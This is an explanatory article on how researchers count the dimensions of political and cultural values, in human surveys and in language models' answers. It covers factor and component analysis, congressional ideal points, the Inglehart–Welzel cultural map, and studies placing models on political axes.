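# The dimensional structure of values in language models

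## What does it mean to count the dimensions of a set of values?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces written answers to written questions. Models will answer questions about taxes, abortion, religion, authority and trade, so researchers give them surveys that political scientists and psychologists wrote for people. The dimensional structure of a model's values describes how those answers are related, including how many independent axes are needed to describe them and whether a single left-right axis is enough.

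An average score can't show how many dimensions a set of values has. Suppose two models answer questions on ten issues, each scored from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Model A scores −0.2 on all ten. Model B scores −1 on six of them and +1 on the other four. Both average −0.2, so a chart of average left–right scores would place them at the same point. But a user who asked both about policing could get a mildly left-wing answer from A and a hard right-wing one from B. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that a voter can likewise come out as a moderate by holding mild opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that cancel out.

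Many surveys make the contrast harder to see. If the only permitted answers are "support" and "oppose", scored −1 and +1, an average of −0.2 over ten questions always means six answers on the left and four on the right, so the survey can't show that Model A's views are mild. The spread of a respondent's answers on such a survey also gives no information beyond the average, since the variance of a set of −1s and +1s with mean m is always 1 − m².

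### From answers to components

An expressed value is a position a model takes in its output when someone asks it a question or gives it a task. The term does not imply that the model believes or experiences anything. Political scientists similarly count legislators' votes because they cannot observe their convictions. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's "ideology" in this behavioural sense.

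To study many expressed values together, researchers arrange them in a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per question. A respondent may be a person, a model, or a character that a model plays. To study the dimensions of these values, researchers look at how the columns vary together across respondents.

Constraint is how well a respondent's position on one issue predicts their position on another. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) introduced it as a matter of degree, measured as an average across individuals. The usual measure for a pair of questions is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance in answers to one question that answers to the other predict.

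A principal component summarises a table of such correlations. The analyst first standardises each question, so that its answers have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then finds the weighted sum of the questions that varies most across respondents. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights could always increase the variance. This sum is the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of k standardised questions add up to k, so dividing an eigenvalue by k gives the component's explained variance, which is its share of the total variance across respondents. A question's loading is its correlation with a component, and the loadings show which issues the component is about.

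Components have no names until an analyst looks at their loadings and chooses one, such as "left–right", and a large component need not be political. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. The component that explained 47.1% of the variance partly reflected how readily a model ascribed inner experience to itself.

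Counting dimensions requires distinguishing position, which is where a respondent stands on an axis, from structure, which is how many axes are needed and which issues load on them. If every respondent moves half a point to the left on every question, all the averages change but the correlations stay the same, because standardising subtracts each question's average. A finding that models lean left is therefore not evidence about how many axes they differ on. Dimensional analysis also can't detect values that all the models share equally. If every model in a sample supports a carbon tax to the same degree, that question has no variance and drops out of the analysis.

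### How strong is a dominant component?

Take k questions, coded so that a higher number always means further right, and suppose that every pair correlates at the same positive r. By symmetry the first component gives all the questions equal weight. Its eigenvalue is then the sum of any row of the correlation table: 1 for the question's correlation with itself, plus r for each of the k − 1 others. Dividing by k gives

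share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 46 questions and r = 0.3, the first component explains (1 + 45 × 0.3)/46 = 14.5/46, or about 32%, of the variance. The other 45 components each have an eigenvalue of 1 − r = 0.7 and explain about 1.5%. The first eigenvalue is about 20 times as large as any other, and most readers of a plot would call the first component dominant.

A correlation of 0.3 is still weak. One answer explains 9% of the variation in another. For two evenly split yes-or-no questions, someone who knows a respondent's answer to one will guess the other correctly 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The component is large because many weak correlations run in the same direction, and the idiosyncrasies of single answers average out in the sum. A respondent's place on the axis can therefore be fairly certain even when their view on any particular issue is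 hard to guess. These numbers are realistic. In the American voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, with 60,000 people and 46 questions, the first component also explained 32% of the variation.

More than one pattern of correlations can produce roughly that figure. If 15 questions are perfectly correlated and the other 31 are unrelated to them and to one another, the first component accounts for 15/46 of the variance, or 33%. One axis then fully determines the answers to a third of the questions and has no bearing on the rest, whereas in the equal-correlation table it is loosely related to all of them. Only the loadings distinguish the two cases. The first component's share also depends on the length of the survey. At r = 0.3, it is 44% for five questions and falls towards 30% as more are added. Even five unrelated questions would give 20%, so shares from surveys of different lengths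 can't be compared without adjustment.

The number of dimensions in the equal-correlation table depends on the counting method. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes counting the uncorrelated, equally large dimensions that would be equivalent to the observed pattern, and the result need not be a whole number. One version divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, which gives 9.1 for 46 questions at r = 0.3. Another, based on entropy, gives the many small eigenvalues more weight and comes to about 25. A factor analyst would report one dimension, because a single hidden cause behind all 46 answers would reproduce every correlation in the table exactly.

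These counts are all correct, but they measure different things. Effective dimensionality includes all variation between respondents, even noise and variation specific to a single question, while factor analysis sets aside whatever is specific to one question. So "the answers reduce to one axis" can mean either that one axis accounts for everything the issues have in common, or that hardly any variation in the answers remains once a respondent's position on the axis is known. The second claim is much stronger, and an r of 0.3 is far too weak to support it.

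### Factors, item response models and chance

A principal component is a sum that the analyst computes from the answers. Factor analysis turns the arrow round and supposes that some unobserved quantity, the factor, produced the answers. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, gives the standard model, which for two factors reads

xᵢⱼ = ηᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + ηᵢ₂λⱼ₂ + εᵢⱼ

Here x is respondent i's answer to question j, the ηs are the respondent's levels on the two factors, the λs are the question's loadings, and ε is a remainder that belongs to that question alone. Because of the remainder, the factors only have to reproduce the correlations between different questions, while components also account for some of each question's own variance, so the two methods give different percentages. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives an example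 with six measures built from a single factor, with loadings from 0.9 to 0.4. The factor accounts for 45% of the variance, and the first component of the same table accounts for 52%. (In the 46-question example the gap is small, 30% against 32%.) The causal reading is an assumption the analyst brings to the data. For people the hidden cause might be temperament or party loyalty, but for language models it is much less clear what it would be.

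Item response models are built for questions with yes-or-no or ordered answers. Political scientists use them to place legislators, and call the resulting positions ideal points. In the one-dimensional version that *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) sets out, the log-odds of a "yes" are ax + b, where x is the lawmaker's position, b is the bill's popularity and a is its polarity. Popularity raises or lowers everyone's chance of voting yes. Polarity fixes how steeply that chance changes along the axis, and a bill with a polarity of zero divides lawmakers for reasons that have nothing to do with the axis. (Psychometricians call these two quantities difficulty and discrimination.)

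Item response models improve on principal component analysis when questions are lopsided. Suppose one axis fully determines the answers to two questions, but half the respondents say yes to the first and 95% say yes to the second. Nine in ten of those who say no to the first still say yes to the second, and the correlation between the two cannot rise above 0.23. A component analysis treats the questions as barely related and may need an extra component for the lopsided one. An item response model attributes the lopsidedness to the popularity of the answer and keeps a single axis. Plots can also add a spurious dimension, by showing a single line as a curve that takes up two dimensions. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) examines the curves that appear when researchers compress the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives. Standard texts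 trace such curves to data that have an underlying order.

Chance is a bigger concern when the respondents are language models, because there are few of them. Some component is always the largest, even in random answers. With only two respondents who differ at all, one component explains all the variance, because two points always lie on a line. For larger tables of pure noise, *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) uses a result from random matrix theory that, with k questions and n respondents, the largest eigenvalue will be close to (1 + √(k/n))². For 46 questions and 60,000 people, that is 1.06, or 2.3% of the variance. For 46 questions and 20 models, it is about 6.3, or 14%.

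Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, guards against counting components that arise by chance. The analyst shuffles the answers to each question separately, which keeps each question's set of answers but destroys the links between questions, then recomputes the eigenvalues. After many shuffles, the analyst keeps the first component of the real data only if its eigenvalue exceeds a high percentile, often the 95th, of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled data. The analyst then compares the second eigenvalue with the shuffled second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails. An older rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, keeps too many. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of AI benchmark scores, it would have kept a second component with an eigenvalue of 1.49, although the threshold from shuffled data was 1.92.

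Parallel analysis can miss real factors in data about values. Dobriban and Owen describe "shadowing", in which a very large first factor inflates the apparent noise and raises the threshold for later factors, so smaller but real ones go undetected. A strong left–right axis could hide a real second axis in this way. They propose subtracting the first factor and searching the remainder. Dobriban finds that parallel analysis works well when each factor loads on more than a few questions, so it might miss an axis that appears only in a survey's two questions on trade. The proofs also assume independent respondents, but models are hardly independent. Several versions from one developer share data and training methods, so a sample of fifty models may contain far fewer than fifty independent cases.

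Passing the test also doesn't correct the reported percentage. Del Giudice notes that small samples push large eigenvalues up and small ones down, which makes a set of answers look simpler than it would in a bigger sample. Even when a first component is real, a good part of its size can come from having too few respondents.

### Something has to vary

All of these methods rely on differences between rows. A single model's fixed answers to 46 questions form one row, which is a point in a 46-dimensional space, and a point has no dimensions. The answers can be spread across left and right, as Model B's are, but correlations can't be computed from one row. The number of dimensions in a model's values is therefore undefined until someone chooses what to vary.

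Psychologists found the same difficulty with people. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults each perform nine cognitive tasks on about a hundred days. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, which is the basis for the general factor of intelligence. Within one person, from day to day, the general factor was much less prominent, and the structure differed from individual to individual. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, had already argued on theoretical grounds that a causal reading of a model of differences between people does not carry over to the single person. *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* demonstrates that surveying everyone once mixes lasting differences between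 people with passing fluctuations and cannot separate them. A single run of a questionnaire over a set of models has the same weakness, since two models may differ lastingly or only because of the wording and the random sampling on that occasion.

Research on language models has varied or inspected four things. The first is the model, which is the most direct transfer from political science. Each row of data is then a different model, and the count of dimensions is the number of ways models differ from one another. The second is the issue. Here researchers hold the model fixed and test whether it takes the same side on every issue. They can't extract an axis from a single respondent, so they usually take one from a reference structure, a set of dimensions derived from human data or theory. They then measure how widely the model's answers scatter along that axis, which is strictly speaking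 a measure of consistency more than dimensionality.

Researchers can also create many respondents from a single model with persona prompts, which instruct it to answer as a person with stated characteristics, such as a retired farmer or a young city-dweller. The answers to several hundred such prompts form a response matrix, and the resulting axes describe how the model portrays differences between people.

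Finally, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from question to answer. They can train a probe, a simple and usually linear predictor, to read a property such as a passage's political slant from those activations. They can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to the activations while it runs to see how its output changes. Here the dimensions are directions in the activations, and the count is the number of separate directions needed to represent the issues.

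These counts can differ even when no one has made an error. For example, twenty models might all share a weaker form of Model B's pattern, left on six issues and right on four, and differ only by a small shift of all ten issues together. An analysis across models subtracts the shared pattern and finds one axis that explains all the differences between them, even though each model leans left on some issues and right on others. Twenty other models might be on the left on every issue and differ by small amounts that are unrelated from issue to issue. Each model is consistent, but an analysis across them finds no dominant axis.

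When a model answers as different characters, the answers reflect its picture of society. A model whose own answers are mixed may still play every conservative as right-wing on every issue if its training text describes conservatives that way, and its characters' views will then line up more neatly than real people's do. The number of dimensions also depends heavily on which characters are chosen. Characters who differ only in party will tend to spread along a party axis, and adding differences of religion, age and country allows more dimensions to appear.

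Activations can differ from all of these, because a network may compute distinctions that never affect its answers, or merge several internal directions into one output. A probe trained on left and right can succeed even if left–right is one direction among many, so its success shows that the information is present but not how many other directions there are. Steering gives somewhat firmer evidence about shared structure. If pushing activations along one direction shifts the answers on taxes, abortion and trade together, those issues share at least part of their route to the output. If only the answers on taxes shift, the direction is narrower than the label "left–right" suggests.

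## How many dimensions do human values have?

Researchers who look for axes in a model's answers usually borrow them from studies of people, and those studies find different numbers of axes. Votes in the US Congress fit a single left–right line closely. The opinions of ordinary citizens fit it less well, and in most countries hardly at all. The World Values Survey, which has run since the early 1980s, yields a map of countries with two axes, neither of them left–right. Some of this variation reflects real differences between groups of people, but much of it depends on whether the respondents fall into opposing camps and whether the analyst compares individuals or national averages.

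### One dimension in Congress

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a family of methods that estimate legislators' positions from roll-call votes, which record each member's choice. W-NOMINATE analyses one Congress at a time. DW-NOMINATE, the best-known version, links successive Congresses to place legislators who served decades apart on the same scale.

In these models, each legislator has an ideal point in a space, representing the policy outcome he or she votes to bring about. The analyst sets the number of dimensions beforehand. Each roll call adds two points, for the proposal and the status quo. Legislators tend to vote for whichever is closer to their ideal point, and they are least predictable when the two are about equally close. The method searches for the positions that best reproduce the recorded votes. It uses no information about what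 the bills contain, so analysts add the label "liberal–conservative" afterward.

To decide how many dimensions they need, researchers fit the model with one, then two, then three, and judge when further dimensions stop helping. Their usual measure is the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE. Its baseline is the guess that every legislator votes with the majority:

APRE = (minority votes − classification errors) / minority votes

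Both quantities are totals over all roll calls. If 40 of 100 senators are in the minority on a vote, the baseline makes 40 errors, and a model that makes 10 errors scores 0.75.

Poole and Rosenthal concluded that about "one-and-a-half" dimensions describe congressional voting over American history, because the second dimension matters only in some periods. Civil rights once divided members of Congress in ways the main dimension did not capture, but it now falls on that dimension, as does abortion. In the contemporary Senate, adding a second dimension does not improve the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE).

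Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, show that two polarised parties can make votes look one-dimensional however many dimensions their members' preferences have. They simulated legislatures of 101 members with between one and 20 issue dimensions. Within each party, members' positions on different dimensions were unrelated, and the two parties' averages differed on at most four dimensions. Members voted on 525 randomly generated proposals, and the researchers analysed the votes with W-NOMINATE. When the parties did not differ, one dimension fitted the votes as well as it does in the real Senate only if members' preferences had between one and three dimensions. When the parties were three standard deviations apart, one dimension fitted that well whether preferences had one, seven or fifteen. Even the Senate of 1959–61, perhaps the least polarised since the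 Second World War, looked like a simulated legislature whose parties were three or four standard deviations apart.

Any respondents who form two distant clusters, whether they are senators or language models, can produce a dominant first component. Suppose views on taxes and abortion are uncorrelated within each party, but the parties are four standard deviations apart on both issues. Each party's average is then 2 away from the centre, which adds 2² = 4 to the within-party variance of 1, so the two issues correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 across the whole chamber. If there are 15 dimensions and the parties are this far apart on four of them, the first component has a variance of 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 out of a total of 31, or 55%, and each of the other fourteen has 3%.

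As a remedy, Aldrich and colleagues propose analysing each party separately. In their simulations, this recovered roughly the right number of dimensions even when the parties were far apart. They then applied the method to Senate votes from 1945 to 2010. Over that period, a single dimension fit votes across the whole chamber increasingly well, but votes within each party showed no such trend and, if anything, moved slightly the other way. The real voting record looked more like that of a simulated Senate with five dimensions and diverging parties than one with a single dimension.

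This evidence is weaker than the simulations. Only votes that split a party can reveal its internal dimensions, and the method assumes that such votes reach the floor more or less at random, even though party leaders have considerable control over the agenda. But *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* supports the same conclusion using a different approach. It breaks the record down by bill and policy area and finds more than one dimension for most major bills in both chambers. One axis still predicts a senator's votes very well, but that doesn't mean senators' preferences have only one dimension.

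### Constraint among ordinary citizens

Most citizens have no party leadership telling them which positions go together. In his 1964 essay on constraint, Converse compared candidates for Congress with the general public. Positions on different domestic issues had an average association of 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. He also argued that opinions on different issues are linked mostly among citizens who follow politics.

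Weak constraint and having many dimensions both make one opinion a poor guide to another, so they are easy to confuse. Marble and Tyler (2021) set out to separate them in *The Structure of Political Choices*. In a public with three strong axes, a person's view on income tax might predict their view on welfare very well and their view on abortion not at all, and an analyst who adds a second and third axis can predict many more answers. In a public with weak constraint, most opinions are particular to the person and the question, so extra axes barely help. An analyst can tell the two apart by hiding some of the answers, fitting the model to the rest, and checking whether another axis improves the predictions of the hidden ones.

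In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) ran a test of this kind on behaviour instead of survey answers. On the social network X, volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X's software places every rater on a single axis and publishes a note only if raters from both ends find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters. A second axis improved predictions of ratings they had held back, and a third added little. They interpret the first axis as left–right politics and the second, which is nearly as large, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations. A second axis learned without any notes on COVID or Ukraine still helped predict ratings of those notes, so the axis doesn't simply reflect topic, although Andreou and Sirivianos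 can't be sure that trust is what carried over. Their raters are also far from a random sample of citizens, since a small minority of them cast most of the ratings.

Some of the weak constraint found in surveys is due to measurement error. A single answer depends partly on wording and mood, and this random error pulls every correlation towards zero. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion. The standard remedy for this error is to combine many questions into a scale. If every pair of answers correlates at 0.3, two scales of ten questions each will correlate at 30/37, or about 0.81. A fair test of whether economic and social views go together therefore has to use scales.

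### Economic and social views outside the United States

Malka, Lelkes and Soto studied whether cultural and economic conservatism go together in 99 nations. They found that a positive correlation, the left–right pattern, is uncommon, and that a negative correlation occurs more often. In countries with a negative correlation, people who want to uphold tradition also tend to want the state to protect them economically.

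Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, reached a similar result with much more data. They combined nine international survey programmes with 23 national election studies, covering 1.14 million people and 1,299 questions. The questionnaires differed between programmes, so they used the 134 questions that appeared in more than one programme to align the programmes' scales. An item response model can then place everyone on the same scale.

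The study scored people on four dimensions: social liberalism, economic left–right, democratic commitment and anti-elite sentiment. The researchers chose dimensions that cover the topics in surveys from around the world and assigned the survey questions to them. The study can therefore show whether these four are related, but not whether human attitudes have four dimensions. There may well be more, because democratic commitment mixes authoritarian values with satisfaction with how democracy is working, and anti-elite sentiment mixes perceptions of corruption with distrust of institutions.

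In the median country, people's social and economic positions are almost uncorrelated (−0.015). The correlation is positive in 46% of the 83 countries where it could be calculated, and exceeds 0.1 in only 19. It is highest in the United States, at 0.70, followed by Canada at 0.46 and Germany at 0.44. It is lowest in Austria, at −0.47, where social conservatives tend to be on the economic left. In the United States, a person's position on one scale accounts for about half of the variance on the other (0.70² = 0.49), while in the median country it accounts for almost none. A language model whose social and economic positions were unrelated would look incoherent if judged against Americans, even though that pattern is ordinary in most of the world.

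Converse's second claim also holds, but only in some countries. Eleven of the 74 countries with data on political interest show constraint. In those eleven, the median correlation rises from 0.12 among the least interested third of the public to 0.36 among the most interested third. In the other 63, it stays close to zero at every level of interest.

Across 80 countries, the distance between political parties hardly predicts how closely citizens' social and economic views align (r = 0.09). The sample was too small to reliably detect a correlation below 0.31, so parties may still have a modest influence on which positions citizens see as belonging together.

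The left–right dimension also misses much of what people disagree about. Of the 81 countries with scores on all four dimensions, 39 are most divided over democratic commitment or anti-elite sentiment. One of them is Iraq, whose public is less divided than most on social and economic questions but more divided on anti-elite sentiment than the publics of over 90% of countries. Anti-elite sentiment resembles the trust axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found among raters on X.

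The economic scale is the weakest part of this evidence. The Afrobarometer, the main survey of African opinion, has no question on economic left–right attitudes, and only five countries in sub-Saharan Africa have scores on all four dimensions. In many other countries the scale uses a single question about redistribution, and only five economic questions link the election studies to the international programmes. Scales with so few questions are noisy. This kind of noise shrinks correlations but doesn't reverse their sign, so it can't explain why more than half of the countries have negative correlations. When Ibrahim and colleagues corrected for it, the median correlation moved only from −0.015 to −0.021, though their correction is probably too small where economic questions are scarcest, because it uses one average reliability for each scale.

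### How the cultural map is built

Schwartz's basic values and moral foundations theory start from psychological ideas about what individuals care about, whereas the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map starts from differences between countries. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe the map's two axes in *Exploring the Unknown*. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies value religion, deference to authority, family ties and national pride, and reject divorce and abortion, while people in secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders, while self-expression values put more weight on tolerance, well-being and quality of life.

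The map rests on ten indicators, which Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) list in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. Five belong mainly to the traditional–secular axis:

- the importance of God
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- respect for authority
- an "autonomy index" of the qualities people want children to learn

The other five belong mainly to the survival–self-expression axis:

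- happiness
- trust in other people
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether the respondent has signed or would sign a petition
- post-materialism, which means ranking goals such as free speech above order and stable prices

The autonomy index, one of the ten indicators, combines four answers, on independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which rebuilds the map's coordinates, therefore counts thirteen variables behind the ten indicators.

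The analyst standardises the indicators and averages them within each country to produce a response matrix with one row per country. A factor analysis of this matrix yields two factors that together account for about 71% of the variance between countries.

The analyst then rotates the axes. Two factors define a plane, and any pair of perpendicular lines in that plane describes the countries equally well. The map uses varimax, which turns the lines until each indicator loads heavily on one and lightly on the other. This makes the axes easier to name and leaves the 71% unchanged. Inglehart and Welzel expect rich countries in the upper right of the map and poor ones in the lower left, so a turn of 45 degrees would give an axis running roughly from poor to rich. The data support two dimensions at this level, but analysts choose these particular two partly for convenience.

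Researchers who need coordinates for a country usually run the component analysis on individual respondents first, score each person on both components, and then average the scores by country with survey weights. Greco and colleagues followed this procedure to place characters played by a language model on the map. Across individuals, two components from the same ten indicators explained only 39% of the variance.

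### From countries to people

The 71% and the 39% are both correct, because they describe different things. A structure among national averages need not exist among the people being averaged. Suppose three people in each of three countries rate their trust in strangers and their acceptance of homosexuality from 0 to 10. Each cell gives trust first and acceptance second.

| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | National average |
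|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

The national averages for trust and acceptance have a correlation of 1, but within each country the correlation is −1, so more trusting people are less accepting. Someone who saw only the averages in the last column would find a single dimension and might conclude that trusting people are also accepting, which is false in all three countries. Social scientists call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

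Real countries overlap far more than these three do. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variance in social liberalism lies within countries and 24% between them. On their other dimensions, the share within countries ranges from 58% to 88%. Suppose that 24% of the variance in each of ten questions lies between countries, that the questions' national averages are perfectly correlated, and that answers to different questions are uncorrelated within each country. Any two questions then correlate at 0.24 when individuals from all countries are pooled. By the formula for equal correlations, the first component explains 100% of the variance among national averages, 32% among the pooled individuals and 10% within a single country.

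Country averages look simpler than individuals for two reasons. First, averaging over a thousand or more respondents nearly removes each person's peculiarities. Second, some causes act on whole countries at once. Rising wealth, for example, might make a society more trusting and more tolerant on average, even if its more trusting citizens are no more tolerant than the rest. Among individuals, two components explain 39% of the variance, compared with the 20% they would explain if the ten questions were unrelated, so the pattern is real but modest. Some of it also comes from differences between countries, because the analysis pools respondents from all of them.

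Averages also don't show how divided a country is. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, Israel and South Korea have almost the same average on social liberalism, but opinions in Israel are spread more than two and a half times as widely.

The two axes are well established at the level of countries. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used data from 65 societies with 75% of the world's population and found the same two dimensions that Inglehart had found in earlier surveys of fewer countries. The two factors explain 71% of the variance in ten indicators, which is far more than chance would produce, since the largest component of pure noise would explain only about 19% with that many indicators and societies. The World Values Survey makes a broader claim in its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), that human belief systems "boil down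 to these two major dimensions". But the evidence for this is a pattern among national averages, which is informative about how Sweden differs from Pakistan, and much less so about how two Swedes differ or what to expect of a language model that researchers place on the map as a single respondent.

### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparing national averages also assumes that people in different countries understand and answer the questions in the same way, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. Signing a petition carries little risk in Sweden but can be dangerous under an authoritarian government, so two people who care equally about having a say may answer differently. There are degrees of measurement invariance. Metric invariance means that each question is equally closely tied to the underlying value in every country. Scalar invariance means, in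 addition, that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answer on average in every country. Without scalar invariance, two national averages may differ even if people in both countries hold the value equally strongly.

Alemán and Woods tested the survey's value orientations in 2016 and judged them comparable only among a small set of advanced post-industrial democracies. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. They refitted each of their dimensions separately in five world regions and checked whether the same questions were closely tied to it in every region. The median correlation between regions was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment but only 0.28 for social liberalism, and they advise readers to treat countries' positions on social liberalism as an ordering only. The meaning of "left" also varies between countries. People who place themselves further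 right are more socially conservative in the United States and France, but slightly more liberal in Slovakia and Czechia, where people still associate "left" with the communist regime.

Welzel and Inglehart replied that Alemán and Woods had applied the wrong test. They argued that a measure of national culture should be judged by how well its country averages predict things outside the survey, such as how democratic a country is. They also argued that answers can correlate weakly among individuals and still form a strong and meaningful pattern among countries.

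The map does well by that standard. Inglehart and Welzel had already used it to predict where 64 societies would fall in the 1999–2001 surveys, 12 of which had never taken part before. Their predictors were a country's wealth, the make-up of its workforce, its years under communist rule and its cultural heritage, all measured earlier. The predicted and actual positions typically fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. Heritage mattered mainly for the traditional–secular axis, where adding it to the economic variables raised the variance explained from 33% to 76%. On the survival–self-expression axis, economic variables alone explained 76%, and adding heritage raised this only to 79%.

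But accurate predictions don't show what the answers measure. Anything that changes as countries grow richer, including how safe it is to sign a petition, would track wealth in the same way. The reply also weakens the case for using the map as a model of how values fit together in one mind. If the pattern can exist among countries without existing among their citizens, then the map is no reason to expect the same two axes in an individual respondent's answers.

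## Do different models line up along one political axis?

If models differ mainly along a left–right axis, a model that is further left than another on taxes should also be further left on abortion. Testing this requires a response matrix with one row per model. Researchers have found large first components and strong correlations in such matrices, but the clearest left–right axis comes from an analysis in which many of the rows represented politicians.

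### An axis that politicians supply

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 policy proposals for the United States on topics such as healthcare, education and immigration. One was to abolish the federal death penalty. The researchers asked models to choose the outcome they preferred from each pair. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, so each pair gave a probability instead of a single choice.

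They then converted these probabilities into utilities, which are numbers that express how strongly a model prefers each outcome. Their method, a Thurstonian model, treats the utility of an outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better option 84% of the time. Only differences between means enter the formula, so the utilities can show that a model ranks a carbon tax above a border wall, but not whether it favours or opposes either of them.

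On a broader set of 500 outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, made up less than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models. They call such consistent preferences coherent, but coherent preferences can have one political dimension or several. For example, a model can rank 150 policies without contradiction and still put left-wing policies first on some issues and right-wing ones first on others.

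In the political analysis, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered as more than 30 political entities, including individual politicians and party averages. A principal component analysis then covered these entities and the language models together. The first component explained 74.0% of the variance and clearly separated left from right, while the second explained 8.8%. The models were bunched closely together.

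As with polarised parties in Congress, two distant groups of politicians could have produced that result on their own. Suppose 15 politicians average +1 on each of 150 policies, another 15 average −1, and 20 models average −0.5. Individuals deviate from their group's average with a variance of 0.2, independently on each policy. The gaps between the groups add 0.66 to the variance of every policy and run in the same direction on all 150. The first component therefore explains about 77% of the variance in the whole table, even though it explains none of the differences among the models, which have no common axis.

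The axis also depends partly on how Llama represents American politics. If Llama plays politicians as more consistent than they are, the first component explains more of the variance. Llama's training data end in December 2023, so it may misplace politicians whose positions have changed since.

A further objection is that the plot's centre is the average of the American politicians and models the researchers chose, measured on policies they wrote, with no weighting by population or importance. Adding more questions on trade or foreign policy, or politicians from India and Brazil, would move the centre and might rotate the axes. Yet Mazeika and colleagues treat position on the plot as evidence of bias. They trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and report that this visibly reduced its political bias. The training moved the model on the plot,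 but whether it became less biased depends on where one puts the centre.

Using real politicians avoids the problem of simulation. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) ran the component analysis only on the answers of 184 members of the Swiss National Council to 67 policy questions. Two components explained 66.8% of the variance, and the first ordered the parties almost exactly as political scientists do. Barmettler then placed 66 models on those axes, and all of them fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's average.

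*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses axes chosen to match experts' scores for parties, and places models in a tight centre-left cluster in each country it covers. The Economist has similarly placed models among US voters, and Aldahoul and colleagues have scaled them against legislators and voters. All these designs are good for locating models relative to people, but because people or experts define the axes, the designs can't show whether models differ from one another along those axes or along others.

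### Three political quizzes

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, analysed models without any human respondents. They gave 26 models three online political quizzes:

- the Political Compass, with 62 propositions, an economic axis and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian
- SapplyValues, with 46 statements and separate scales for economics, authority and cultural progressivism
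- 8Values, with 70 statements and scales for economic equality, diplomacy, civil liberty and societal progress

Each model took each quiz ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models had average scores in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left and slightly authoritarian. One of seven further models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, scored as economically right-wing. The lines between quadrants depend on how the quiz's makers chose to score it, so these results are better evidence of where the models cluster on the quiz than of how left-wing they are compared with any real population.

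Scores can only be compared between models if they don't depend too much on wording. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the seven additional models the quizzes with ten different opening phrases, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". Differences between models explained at least 90% of the variance on almost every scale, and differences between phrases explained no more than 2%. The exception was the SapplyValues authority scale, where differences between models explained 73%. Most of the other 27% was explained by neither the model nor the phrase.

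On the Political Compass's economic axis, Grok 4.1 Fast was so far from the other six models that removing it eliminates about 85% of the variation between models. Even without it, model identity would explain more than 95% of the variance. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that similar changes in wording significantly shifted the scores of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. These results are compatible because wording can have a detectable effect within one model that is still minor compared with the differences between models. Both tests changed only a few introductory words, so neither rules out larger effects from changing the questions themselves.

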